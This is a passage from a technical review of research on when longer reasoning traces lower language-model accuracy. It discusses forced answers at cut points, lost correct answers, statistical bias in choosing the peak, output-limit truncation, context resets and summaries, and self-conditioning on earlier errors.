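A forced answer is the one a model gives when its reasoning is stopped early, and it may not appear anywhere in the trace. *MamaReason* (2026), on clinical language models, contrasts this with passive reading, which records only answers already written in the trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked for the first point at which a correct solution stated its answer. On three of four benchmarks, the median solution ended there. So a model that could have answered correctly halfway through had not necessarily finished solving the problem.

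### Correct answers that later disappear

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues define the reasoning a model needs for a question as the shortest prefix of its trace from which it answers correctly. They cut each trace at every line break, starting with no reasoning at all, and forced one answer at each cut. They call the reasoning after the first correct cut harmful if the final answer is wrong and verbose if it is right.

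Most of their experiments used models that answer questions about images. These models lost a correct answer on 3.9% of questions in one model-benchmark pair and on 23.3% in another. Two text-only models also had large losses.

| Model and benchmark | Final accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct cut | Wrong final answers that were right at an earlier cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 50% |
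| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 57% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 80% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 55% |

A single correct answer at any cut is enough to count, which can happen by luck on GPQA because each question has only four options. A model that guesses at random at five independent cuts has a 76% chance of being right at least once, and Qwen3's GPQA traces had about 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should produce more lost answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, but they found lost answers on 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form ones. However, the two formats used different questions, so this comparison can't isolate how much luck contributed to the multiple-choice figure. Luck is a poor explanation for the AIME results, since answers there are whole numbers up to 999, though AIME 2025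 has only 30 problems.

Forced answers also fluctuate from one cut to the next. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 models give an answer after every sentence of their traces. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer changed and reverted within a few sentences about three times per trace. They treat these changes as noise and filter them out by accepting a new answer only after it has persisted for several sentences. Without such a filter, a momentary switch to the right answer counts as the point where the model solved the problem. Closer cuts also catch more of these switches. When Zhou and colleagues halved the spacing between cuts from 512 to 256 tokens, the number of traces that lost a correct answer rose from 5 to 7 out of 240.

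Shorter output did not solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five consecutive steps. The average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions with a lost correct answer reportedly rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. If the stopped traces were prefixes of the full ones, that share could have risen by no more than 2.2 points, the drop in accuracy. Each additional loss would have to come from a trace that stopping turned from right to wrong, and each trace that stopping rescued would lower the share. Either the runs or the way of counting must have differed, and the accuracy figures are the safer evidence.

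Stopping early fails partly because later reasoning also repairs mistakes. *CALM* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when it was stopped as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed, and 56.4% when it finished its trace. Zhou and colleagues tested 44 versions of practical stopping rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none improved accuracy while saving tokens.

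### How much accuracy falls after its peak

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues estimated how accuracy changes over the course of a trace. Six open-weight models wrote 16 traces for each of 963 questions. The researchers cut the traces about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. For each trace, they found the earliest cut with the highest measured accuracy, then calculated how much of the thinking came after it and how far accuracy had fallen by the end.

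Depending on the model, between 41.1% and 74.4% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points. These figures varied even more across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average trace, in tokens | Final accuracy | Thinking after the peak | Loss from peak to end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3,678 | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13,121 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
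| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,659 | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5,668 | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |

MATH-500 had the most surplus reasoning and the smallest loss, so reasoning past the peak is often harmless. Some of the surplus may also be an artefact of the procedure. Guan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens and prompted for step-by-step reasoning, so a model stopped early could continue reasoning in its answer. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by limiting forced answers to 48 tokens. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the models still solved 69% of the MATH-500 problems with no thinking.

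### Picking the highest point of a noisy curve

The highest point on a measured accuracy curve is partly high by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at every cut, and the experimenter samples 16 answers at each of 33 cuts, about the number in a trace of average length. The highest measured accuracy will average about 75%. The final cut isn't selected for its high score, so its measured accuracy will average 50%, and the curve will show an average loss of about 25 points even though true accuracy never changed. Real curves are less noisy when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which is one reason losses on MATH-500 look small.

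Guan and colleagues measured the average loss with different numbers of sampled answers per cut. It was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16, and they caution that 16 may still be too few. The four figures lie almost on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, and extending that line to unlimited sampling gives a loss of about 7 points. By that rough extrapolation, about a fifth of the reported loss is noise. Choosing the peak with half of the answers and measuring its accuracy with the other half would remove the bias, but the published figures use the same answers for both.

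More sampling would not remove the effect of guessing. Suppose a trace ends on a wrong GPQA option, but at ten earlier cuts the model would have guessed at random among the four options. Its true accuracy is 25% at those cuts and zero at the end. With 16 answers per cut, the highest of the ten measured accuracies will average 42%. The models got 37% of GPQA questions wrong, so if all their wrong traces looked like this, the average loss would be about 16 points, close to the reported 17. The ten cuts are hypothetical, but the example shows that a large loss on GPQA needn't mean that models solved the questions and then abandoned the correct answers.

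Choosing one stopping point per question instead of one per trace also reduces the noise, because each accuracy is then an average over 256 answers. The best such choices would raise average accuracy from 72% to about 76%, compared with 81% when Guan and colleagues chose the best point for every trace. The gap between 76% and 81% reflects both noise and real differences between traces, since one attempt may go wrong earlier than another.

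Zhou and colleagues avoided choosing a peak by taking the first checkpoint within 2,048 tokens at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer, regardless of how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, mostly one per qualifying MATH-500 problem, and the model continued from each point four more times. It lost the correct answer in 3.6% of the continuations (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%), and it never lost the answer at 348 of the points. When the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, only 48% of the new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98% for the other traces. Losses therefore came mostly from particular problems.

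Using the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model (two of 110 traces) and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one (two of 80). These results are consistent with the small loss on MATH-500 in the larger study, but they provide little evidence about harder tasks or larger models.

### A later cut has more of both

Truncation removes deliberation and context together, so these curves alone can't show which of the two caused a drop in accuracy. If accuracy peaks at 4,000 tokens and is lower at 12,000, the experimenter has measured $A(4,4)$ and $A(12,12)$ in the two-by-two design, but not $A(4,12)$ or $A(12,4)$.

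Comparing benchmarks provides a little more information. AIME traces were more than twice as long as GPQA traces, but accuracy fell less than a third as much on AIME. Length alone can't explain this difference, although the tasks also differ in how easily a model can guess the answer and how much earlier work it must reuse.

Reading the passage where a correct answer disappears could help identify the cause. An explicit decision to revise the answer suggests a search failure, while a change without any stated reason would better fit poor use of the context. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model lost a correct answer on AIME. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 its output degraded and the answer changed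 without clear justification.

The high share of explicit revisions may partly reflect the method, because the experimenters prolonged the reasoning by inserting "Wait", which prompts the model to reconsider. The paper's counts of answer changes are unreliable. It describes them as totals from each budget up to 16,000 tokens. Such totals cannot increase as the starting budget rises, yet the number of correct answers lost increases from 31 to 83.

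Even an explicit revision can start with a context failure, as when a model rejects a correct count because it misstates a condition it wrote 8,000 tokens earlier. A reader would have to check whether the model misquoted the earlier text or quoted it correctly and then reasoned badly. The error types in *Thinking Past the Answer* don't separate these two causes. A language model classified 4,842 traces that had lost a correct answer, mostly as misreadings of the image and logical errors, with few calculation errors. In one trace, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although herring increased in its own explanation. The switch could be a logical error or a failure to use what the model had written.

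*Know When to Stop* (2026) compared similar-length traces from a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems and found more unproductive self-reflection in the incorrect ones. Context length can't explain a difference between traces of the same length. But a model that is already failing to solve a problem will also reflect unproductively, so the comparison doesn't show that the reflection caused the errors.

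A more direct test, which no one seems to have published, would shorten the context while keeping the result of the reasoning. At a late point where the model still has the right answer, the experimenter would delete the middle of the trace, keep the question and the latest conclusion, recompute the key-value cache from the edited text, and let the model continue. If the model then loses the answer less often than with the full trace, something about the middle was lowering accuracy. To find out whether its length or its content was responsible, the experimenter would add a third condition that replaces the middle with neutral text of the same length.

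### Traces cut off by an output limit

An output limit also truncates traces, but the experimenter doesn't then ask for an answer. If the missing answer is counted as wrong, as Golikov and colleagues did in their test with several problems in one prompt, running out of tokens looks like a reasoning failure. The longest traces are the most likely to reach the limit, so measured accuracy falls as traces get longer even if longer reasoning does no harm.

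Truncation can have a large effect on how much accuracy appears to fall with length. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a 4,096-token limit cut off 41% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces and 37% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Across all traces, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger with every additional 512 tokens. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points. When the smaller model was run with a 16,384-token limit, 11% of its traces still reached it.

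Excluding unfinished runs can create the opposite error. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether thinking stops a model from committing to a wrong answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help, with a wrong-commitment rate of 45% to 95%, depending on the condition. But 35 runs gave no answer, and in 31 of them the limit interrupted the thinking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished, the rate was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

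Averages can hide such cut-offs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the median share of cut-off outputs was low on every benchmark, but one model reached the limit on 85.9% of its attempts at ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Raising the limit doesn't always help. On another benchmark, CogniLoad, about half of the text at the end of cut-off outputs was repeated phrases, so many of those models were probably stuck in a loop.

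*Put the World Back* (2026), a study of reasoning about time series, distinguishes four kinds of unfinished run, in which the model is still doing new analysis, has reopened a question it had already answered, is writing up its conclusion, or is repeating itself. Only a run that reached a correct answer and then reopened the question could have lost that answer through further deliberation.

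## Summarized traces and context resets: more deliberation in a short context

Padding produces a short deliberation in a long context. To produce a long deliberation in a short context, a program resets the context at intervals while the model works, deleting most of its reasoning tokens and leaving only the question and a short record of progress. The model still writes as many reasoning tokens in total as before. If the decline in accuracy disappears with these resets, that suggests the long context caused it, whereas a decline that remains suggests the deliberation did.

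Most researchers who built such methods wanted to save computation. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length of a continuous trace, but only linearly with the number of tokens when the context length is capped. In most of their experiments, accuracy under ordinary reasoning levels off instead of falling, so there is no decline for the resets to remove.

### Resets with a short carryover

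In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) introduced a procedure called Delethink. The model receives a question and reasons as usual for up to 8,000 tokens. If it hasn't finished, the program deletes everything it has written except the last 4,000 tokens and the first 100, which may contain a plan. The model then reads the question and the remaining text afresh and writes up to 4,000 more tokens. The cycle repeats until the model answers or runs out of chunks. With a chunk size of $C$, a carryover of $m$ and at most $I$ chunks, the reasoning budget is

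$$T=C+(I-1)(C-m)$$

Five chunks therefore allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the context never holds much more than 8,000 tokens plus the question. The program also clears the key-value cache at every reset, so only what the carryover states in words survives from the deleted text. The carryover is the raw end of the previous chunk, including any recent mistakes, rather than a summary.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 under these conditions, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. This training rewards the model for ending each chunk with whatever it will need after the reset. For comparison, they trained the same model with nearly identical settings to reason in one continuous trace of up to 24,000 tokens.

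With equal budgets of 24,000 tokens, the Delethink model, which resets its context, was more accurate than the model with continuous traces on three sets of competition problems, and equal or slightly better on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). A model trained on continuous traces of up to 8,000 tokens did worse than both, so the extra deliberation was useful. By its fifth chunk, the Delethink model had lost access to about 16,000 tokens of its own work, apparently without losing accuracy.

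Beyond the trained budget, the continuous model levelled off at around 24,000 tokens, while the model with resets kept improving up to 128,000. It needed up to 140,000 tokens to solve some AIME 2025 problems.

That contrast is weaker evidence of long-context degradation than it looks. Aghajohari and colleagues measured accuracy at each budget by cutting traces off at that length. A trace that ended with the right answer stays right at every larger budget, so if unfinished traces count as wrong, as they did in training, accuracy can level off but cannot fall as the budget grows. The plateau shows only that few more traces reached a correct answer after 24,000 tokens, perhaps because the model had been trained to finish within that limit and had stopped by then. The Delethink model, by contrast, never processed a context longer than those it was trained on, however many chunks it used.

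### Resets without retraining

Aghajohari and colleagues applied resets to the continuous model, which had never trained with them. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. The weights and questions stayed the same and only the handling of the context changed, so a difference in training cannot explain the gain.

However, the resets also changed how long the model reasoned. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model with fewer than 8,000 tokens in its context behaves as if it had plenty of budget left, so it keeps reasoning. The gain was smaller with chunks of 16,000 tokens, which fits their explanation and long-context degradation equally well.

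A comparison with forced continuation is closer to the original question, because accuracy does fall under forced continuation. When the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was forced to continue up to 20 times, its average reasoning length on AIME 2024 grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and its accuracy dropped steadily. The table compares the methods on three R1 distillations without retraining.

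| Model size and benchmark | Ordinary reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens | Forced continuation | Delethink resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.3% | 24.6% | 37.2% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2025 | 23.6% | 19.9% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 40.5% | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| 14 billion, AIME 2024 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| 14 billion, AIME 2025 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% |

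For the two smaller models, forcing more reasoning into a long context lowered accuracy, while context resets raised it. The long-context explanation predicts this pattern, but the two methods also lead to different kinds of deliberation. The "Wait" in forced continuation prompts the model to reopen a problem it has already solved, whereas a reset interrupts unfinished work without suggesting that anything is wrong. Adding "Wait" to the reset condition would separate the effect of context length from the effect of the kind of deliberation. The token budgets are also unclear, since the paper describes them as equal in one place and as specific to each method in another.

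One failure under forced continuation shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The model correctly solved a geometry problem in 9,287 tokens and confirmed its answer, 113, when forced to continue. Forced again, it reopened the problem and ended with 15, which it derived from a length of 13/2 that it wrongly attributed to the problem statement. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute the error to second-guessing, which is a failure of search, but poor use of the context could also cause a model to misreport the question.

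Larger models gained little from resets. Without retraining, Qwen3-30B-A3B did at least as well with 16,000-token chunks as with continuous reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b did almost as well. Both fell behind with 8,000-token chunks. If long traces seriously impaired these models, resets should have helped them more, unless the resets also deleted enough useful text to cancel the benefit.

A loss of accuracy under context resets can come from missing facts, so it doesn't prove that the deliberation was harmful. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3 was more accurate on mathematics and programming when more tokens were carried over between chunks, while the R1 distillations did as well with 1,000 carried over as with 7,000. In crosswords, where the model has to remember the words it has found, resets made little difference on 7-by-7 grids but lowered accuracy below that of continuous reasoning on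 14-by-14 grids.

### Written summaries

A model can also summarize its progress instead of keeping the end of its last chunk. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason for a few thousand tokens, list their intermediate conclusions, and start the next round with only the question and that list. The final round ends with an answer instead of a summary.

To create training examples, they split 220,000 long DeepSeek-R1 traces into segments of up to 4,000 tokens, at sentence or paragraph boundaries, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarize the reasoning up to each break. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the segmented traces and another on the originals. Both training sets contained the same reasoning apart from the summaries, so this comparison controls for training better than most.

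Summaries raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all three main benchmarks. The original model has a context window of only 4,000 tokens, so it might be expected to struggle with long traces. Yan and colleagues therefore also took a copy of the model, extended its position encoding (which marks each token's position) to cover 32,000 tokens, and then trained it on ordinary traces.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
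|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 89.5% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary traces, stretched position encoding | 90.9% | 30.6% | 48.3% |
| Segments with summaries | 91.3% | 44.0% | 53.0% |

The stretched encoding keeps the reasoning in one long context but makes distant positions more familiar to the model. It recovered about half of the gain on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that the long context caused part of the original gap. It also recovered most of the small gain on MATH-500, but this is weak evidence because repeated training runs varied by 1 to 2 points. It recovered none of the 11-point gain on AIME, which has the hardest problems.

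The benefit was smaller in larger models. Averaged over all questions, summaries added 5.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 4.1 for the 7-billion, 0.1 for the 14-billion and 1.2 for the 32-billion. The two smaller models belong to a series specialized in mathematics, so size isn't the only difference between them and the larger two.

Some of the gain from summaries comes from ordinary reasoning runs being cut off before they finished. Yan and colleagues state an output limit of about 32,000 tokens for ordinary reasoning, but their main results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model match those they report elsewhere for a 16,000-token limit, which left 32% of its AIME runs unfinished. With summaries, the model could use ten rounds of up to 8,192 tokens each. When the comparison uses the 32,000-token results for ordinary reasoning, the advantage of summaries shrinks from about 4 points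 to 2 on MATH-500, from 10 to 7 on AIME 2024 and from 9 to 8 on GPQA Diamond.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning in a successor, *InftyThink+*. They first fine-tuned the model on segments of up to 6,000 tokens, then rewarded it for a correct final answer, sharing the reward across all the rounds that led to it. This made summaries that helped later rounds more likely. They trained a second copy on continuous traces and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks.

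| Model and stage | Continuous traces | Rounds with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, after | 47.3% | 54.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, before | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, after | 57.1% | 58.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models already reasoned in short contexts when they used summaries, but this gave them little or no advantage. Most of the gap appeared after training. In the smaller model, continuous traces grew only from 12,100 to 14,500 tokens on average, so a growing penalty for context length probably doesn't explain the gap. The model with summaries also wrote more, about 20,000 tokens. But it didn't need the extra deliberation to have an advantage, because a version trained to use fewer rounds wrote only 10,700 tokens and still reached 50.6%.

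InftyThink+ is partly a response to what its introduction calls the loss of early information in long traces. Its results are compatible with that problem, but they fit better with the idea that the model has to learn to benefit from summaries, by discovering what to record and how to use it.

### Short rounds with unmodified models

In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) tested short-context rounds on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without retraining either. In their sequential method, the model first solves a problem. In the next round, it sees the problem and its written solution, but not the reasoning that led to that solution, and tries to improve it.

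When o3-mini refined its solutions over several rounds, with up to 16,000 thinking tokens per round and 49,000 in total, it scored 81.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.9% for a single long trace. Madaan and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the single trace was limited to about 25,000 thinking tokens, so the refined solutions received more deliberation. A version that also wrote several drafts in parallel scored 86.7%, though it also had the benefits of parallel sampling.

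Refinement could continue for many rounds without visible harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.4% on AIME 2024 after 17 rounds and about 442,000 tokens. This result can't be compared with a continuous trace of the same length, because the model is limited to 24,576 thinking tokens at a time. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, refinement in short contexts beat one long trace but lost to independent attempts.

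### What a summary changes besides length

A summary removes wrong turns and abandoned calculations along with the tokens they occupied. If those errors were misleading the model, accuracy would improve even if length had never mattered. Madaan and colleagues showed how much the content of a short record can matter by using the correct answers to choose which two earlier solutions to pass to the next round. Accuracy dropped sharply when they passed on only wrong solutions, especially for o3-mini, and rose when they passed on correct ones. Both conditions carried two solutions, so a difference in length is an unlikely cause. (Other experiments delete selected thoughts from a trace and leave the rest in place.)

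Summaries can also omit something the model needs. In InftyThink, the summaries in the training data covered all the reasoning so far, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 26.0% on AIME 2024. When Yan and colleagues instead trained the model on summaries of only the latest segment, it scored 19.5%, close to the 16.0% it reached when trained on ordinary traces. Both kinds of summary kept the context short, but with latest-segment summaries the model gradually lost its earlier conclusions.

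Yan and colleagues isolated the effect of summary quality in InftyThink+ by replacing the model's own summaries with ones written by another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, the replacements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. After it, they lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, presumably because the model had learned to write summaries that suited how it continued its reasoning. Changing only the summaries moved accuracy by 2 or 3 points, about as much as using summaries had gained before reinforcement learning.

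Additional training is another difference. In the original InftyThink study, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 was given summaries written by one of three models, without having been trained to use them. Seven of the nine scores were lower than with ordinary reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 34.7% to between 26.8% and 31.9%, depending on the summarizer. The shorter context didn't help enough to offset the unfamiliar format and the lost information. Delethink did better without retraining, perhaps because the end of a model's own trace looks more like ordinary reasoning than a list of conclusions does.

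### The missing condition: a summary with padding

To find out whether the shorter context itself helps, an experimenter would keep the summary and restore the length. No one seems to have published this comparison. The model would continue from the same point in its reasoning under three conditions: with the full trace, with a summary in its place, and with the same summary followed by neutral padding up to the length of the original trace. Let $F$, $S$ and $P$ be the accuracies in these conditions. The benefit of summarizing then divides into

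$$S-F=(S-P)+(P-F)$$

The difference $S-P$ measures the effect of length, because the two conditions have the same summary but different lengths. The difference $P-F$ measures the effect of replacing the trace's content with the summary at constant length. As a made-up example, suppose accuracy is 65% with the full trace ($F$) and 75% with the summary ($S$). If the padded summary ($P$) gives 73%, length accounts for 2 of the 10 points and content for 8. If it gives 67%, length accounts for 8 and content for 2.

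The same design would work for Delethink. At the start of chunk $l$, the program has deleted about $(l-1)(C-m)$ tokens, or 16,000 by the fifth chunk in the main experiment. At every reset, the experimenter would insert that much neutral text where the deleted reasoning used to be, between the opening 100 tokens and the carryover. For written summaries, it would be worth testing padding both before and after the summary. Only padding after the summary separates its conclusions from the new reasoning, so comparing the two would show whether distance or the total number of tokens matters more.

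Two problems from the padding experiments would return. *Reasoning Shift* found that padding tends to shorten the reasoning that follows, so the experimenter would have to record how much the model writes after each reset and compare answers where that amount is equal. A model trained to work in 8,000-token contexts could also fail simply because it wasn't trained on padded ones. The safest models to test are those that handle resets without retraining, such as the larger R1 distillations. Otherwise, the experimenter could train another copy of the model with the padding in place.

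Code padding did no harm in Gu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that $P$ might be close to $S$. But the padding came before any reasoning began, so the model never had to continue from notes far back in its context.

### Iteration on a fixed-size state

Additional computation can do harm even when no context grows. Bansal and colleagues' recurrent networks collapsed after too many iterations until the researchers fed the original problem back in at every step. This doesn't show that language models decline for the same reason, because the original question stays in their context while they reason.

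Resets make a language model more like those networks. Under Delethink, the model keeps only a bounded piece of text between chunks, and the next chunk replaces it. The program also supplies the question again at every reset, much as Bansal and colleagues' repair does. So the benefit of resets might come mostly from having a copy of the question nearby, rather than from the deletion. An experimenter could test this by inserting the question into an ordinary trace every 4,000 tokens and deleting nothing. If that worked as well as Delethink, the distance to the question would explain the drop in accuracy better than the total number of tokens.

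A state that is too small also causes failures. With chunks of 2,000 tokens and a carryover of 1,000, the R1 distillations almost never finished within their budget. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the short context, with position numbers restarting at each reset, biases the models towards continuing. Whatever the cause, these models deliberated at great length in a very short context and achieved little.

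*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also builds a fixed-size state into a language model, in this case one with 500 million parameters that reads its input in small chunks. After each chunk, one added module writes a short thought and another compresses it into fixed-size vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk of input. The thoughts never lengthen the context, but the model can still attend to the earlier input.

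Amos and colleagues trained this model to track a coin through up to 10 flips and tested it on sequences of 10 to 100. It was right 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the same base model trained to write out its reasoning. After training on up to 40 flips, the scores were 100% and 64%. The growing context may have hurt the written reasoning, but guessing between heads and tails would score 50%, so the model that scored 12% was probably failing to produce a valid answer on long sequences. That could happen for many reasons other than poor use of its context. The experiment also can't show whether too much thinking does harm, because the number of updates depends on the length of the input. Testing this would require letting the model keep updating its state after the last flip and checking whether it still gave the right answer.

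## Errors left in the context, and what happens when they are deleted

Errors made during search stay in the context, and the model reads them as it generates every later step, so neither bad search nor long context alone fully explains the drop in accuracy.

Errors in the context can look like long-context degradation. In an invented example, a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps while its context is free of errors and on 3% of steps once the context contains one, regardless of context length. By step 200, there is an 86% chance that the context already contains an error, so the average error rate at that step is 2.7%. A plot of error rate against position would show the model becoming less reliable as the trace grew, and a reader might blame the length. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to vary the number of errors in the context while keeping its length fixed.

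### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no search. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its value to a running total and reports the new total. The model is given both the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to look up each number and add it. In the main experiments, the models answered without writing any reasoning.

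A turn counts as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were almost the same length whatever their error rate, so differences in accuracy between them measure the effect of the errors. With an error-free history, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, a loss that Sinha and colleagues attribute to context length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, and this additional loss is the self-conditioning effect.

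Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and a version of Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but became less accurate as the error rate in the history rose. One possible explanation is that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of wrong answers.

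The drop in accuracy with an error-free history may not be due to length alone. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup. By turn 100 the total is often several hundred, so the model has to add larger numbers. This problem doesn't affect the measurement of self-conditioning, which compares histories at the same turn.

A model that tried to correct a wrong total would also lose marks, because its new total would differ from the previous one by more than the latest value. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the decline. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add several values in one turn without written reasoning, none could reliably add more than six, so they could hardly have been re-adding a hundred.

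Self-conditioning can only lower accuracy after the first mistake, so it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run. In the invented example, 13% of 200-step runs contain no errors, the same as if the error rate had stayed at 1% throughout, but the average number of errors rises from 2 to about 4.3. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B completed 15 turns of the running sum without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Self-conditioning matters more in a long reasoning trace, where a model may recover from one mistake but not from several.

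### Reasoning models and old errors

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in its context.

However, the chat format deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the answers, and the new reasoning did not refer back to those answers. If the models added up the values afresh each time, they had no use for the wrong totals. The result therefore shows that reasoning models can ignore old answers they don't need, but not that they can ignore errors in the trace they are writing, where earlier steps stay in the context and later steps may depend on them. On the other hand, a model can correct a mistake within a single trace before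 it answers.

In the test most like a single reasoning trace, Sinha and colleagues kept the reasoning in the history. They used a program to write worked steps containing errors, and gave these to Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step. Accuracy again fell as the error rate rose. But the researchers caution that such histories are hard to control, because the error can be in the lookup or in the addition, and changing only the final total would make it inconsistent with the steps before it.

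Reasoning models also resist errors less well when the error is a worked solution to the problem they have to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told 11 reasoning models to check each one before producing a new solution. They chose questions that strong open-weight models solved on some attempts and failed on others, and sampled 16 answers per question. The table gives accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.

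| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

An incorrect draft adds tokens as well as an error, so its length could also lower accuracy. But on these problems, the second draft roughly doubled the added text and lowered accuracy very little further, which is hard to reconcile with length doing much harm. On science and general-knowledge questions, the second draft usually did lower accuracy further. Correct drafts also lengthen the prompt, but they generally raised accuracy. Since they contain the answer, their benefit could hide a small harm from length.

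On most benchmarks, an incorrect draft in the prompt still lowered accuracy when the prompt said the draft was wrong and warned against copying its answer. Cheng and colleagues found that in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

They also had gpt-oss-20b revise its own latest answer over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved. Each round's prompt contained only the previous attempt, so this is one of the clearer cases of more deliberation lowering accuracy without an ever longer context.

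### Wrong first steps

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether early errors in a trace affect its final answer. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, made the model answer from that step alone, and compared that answer with the final one. For a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer.

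That figure is a correlation, and differences in question difficulty could explain much of it. Liao and colleagues still found drops of 33% to 43% after sorting the questions into three difficulty levels, but each level covers a wide range, and sorting questions doesn't control for whether a particular attempt was confused. A wrong answer after the first step may also just mean that the model hasn't finished the problem.

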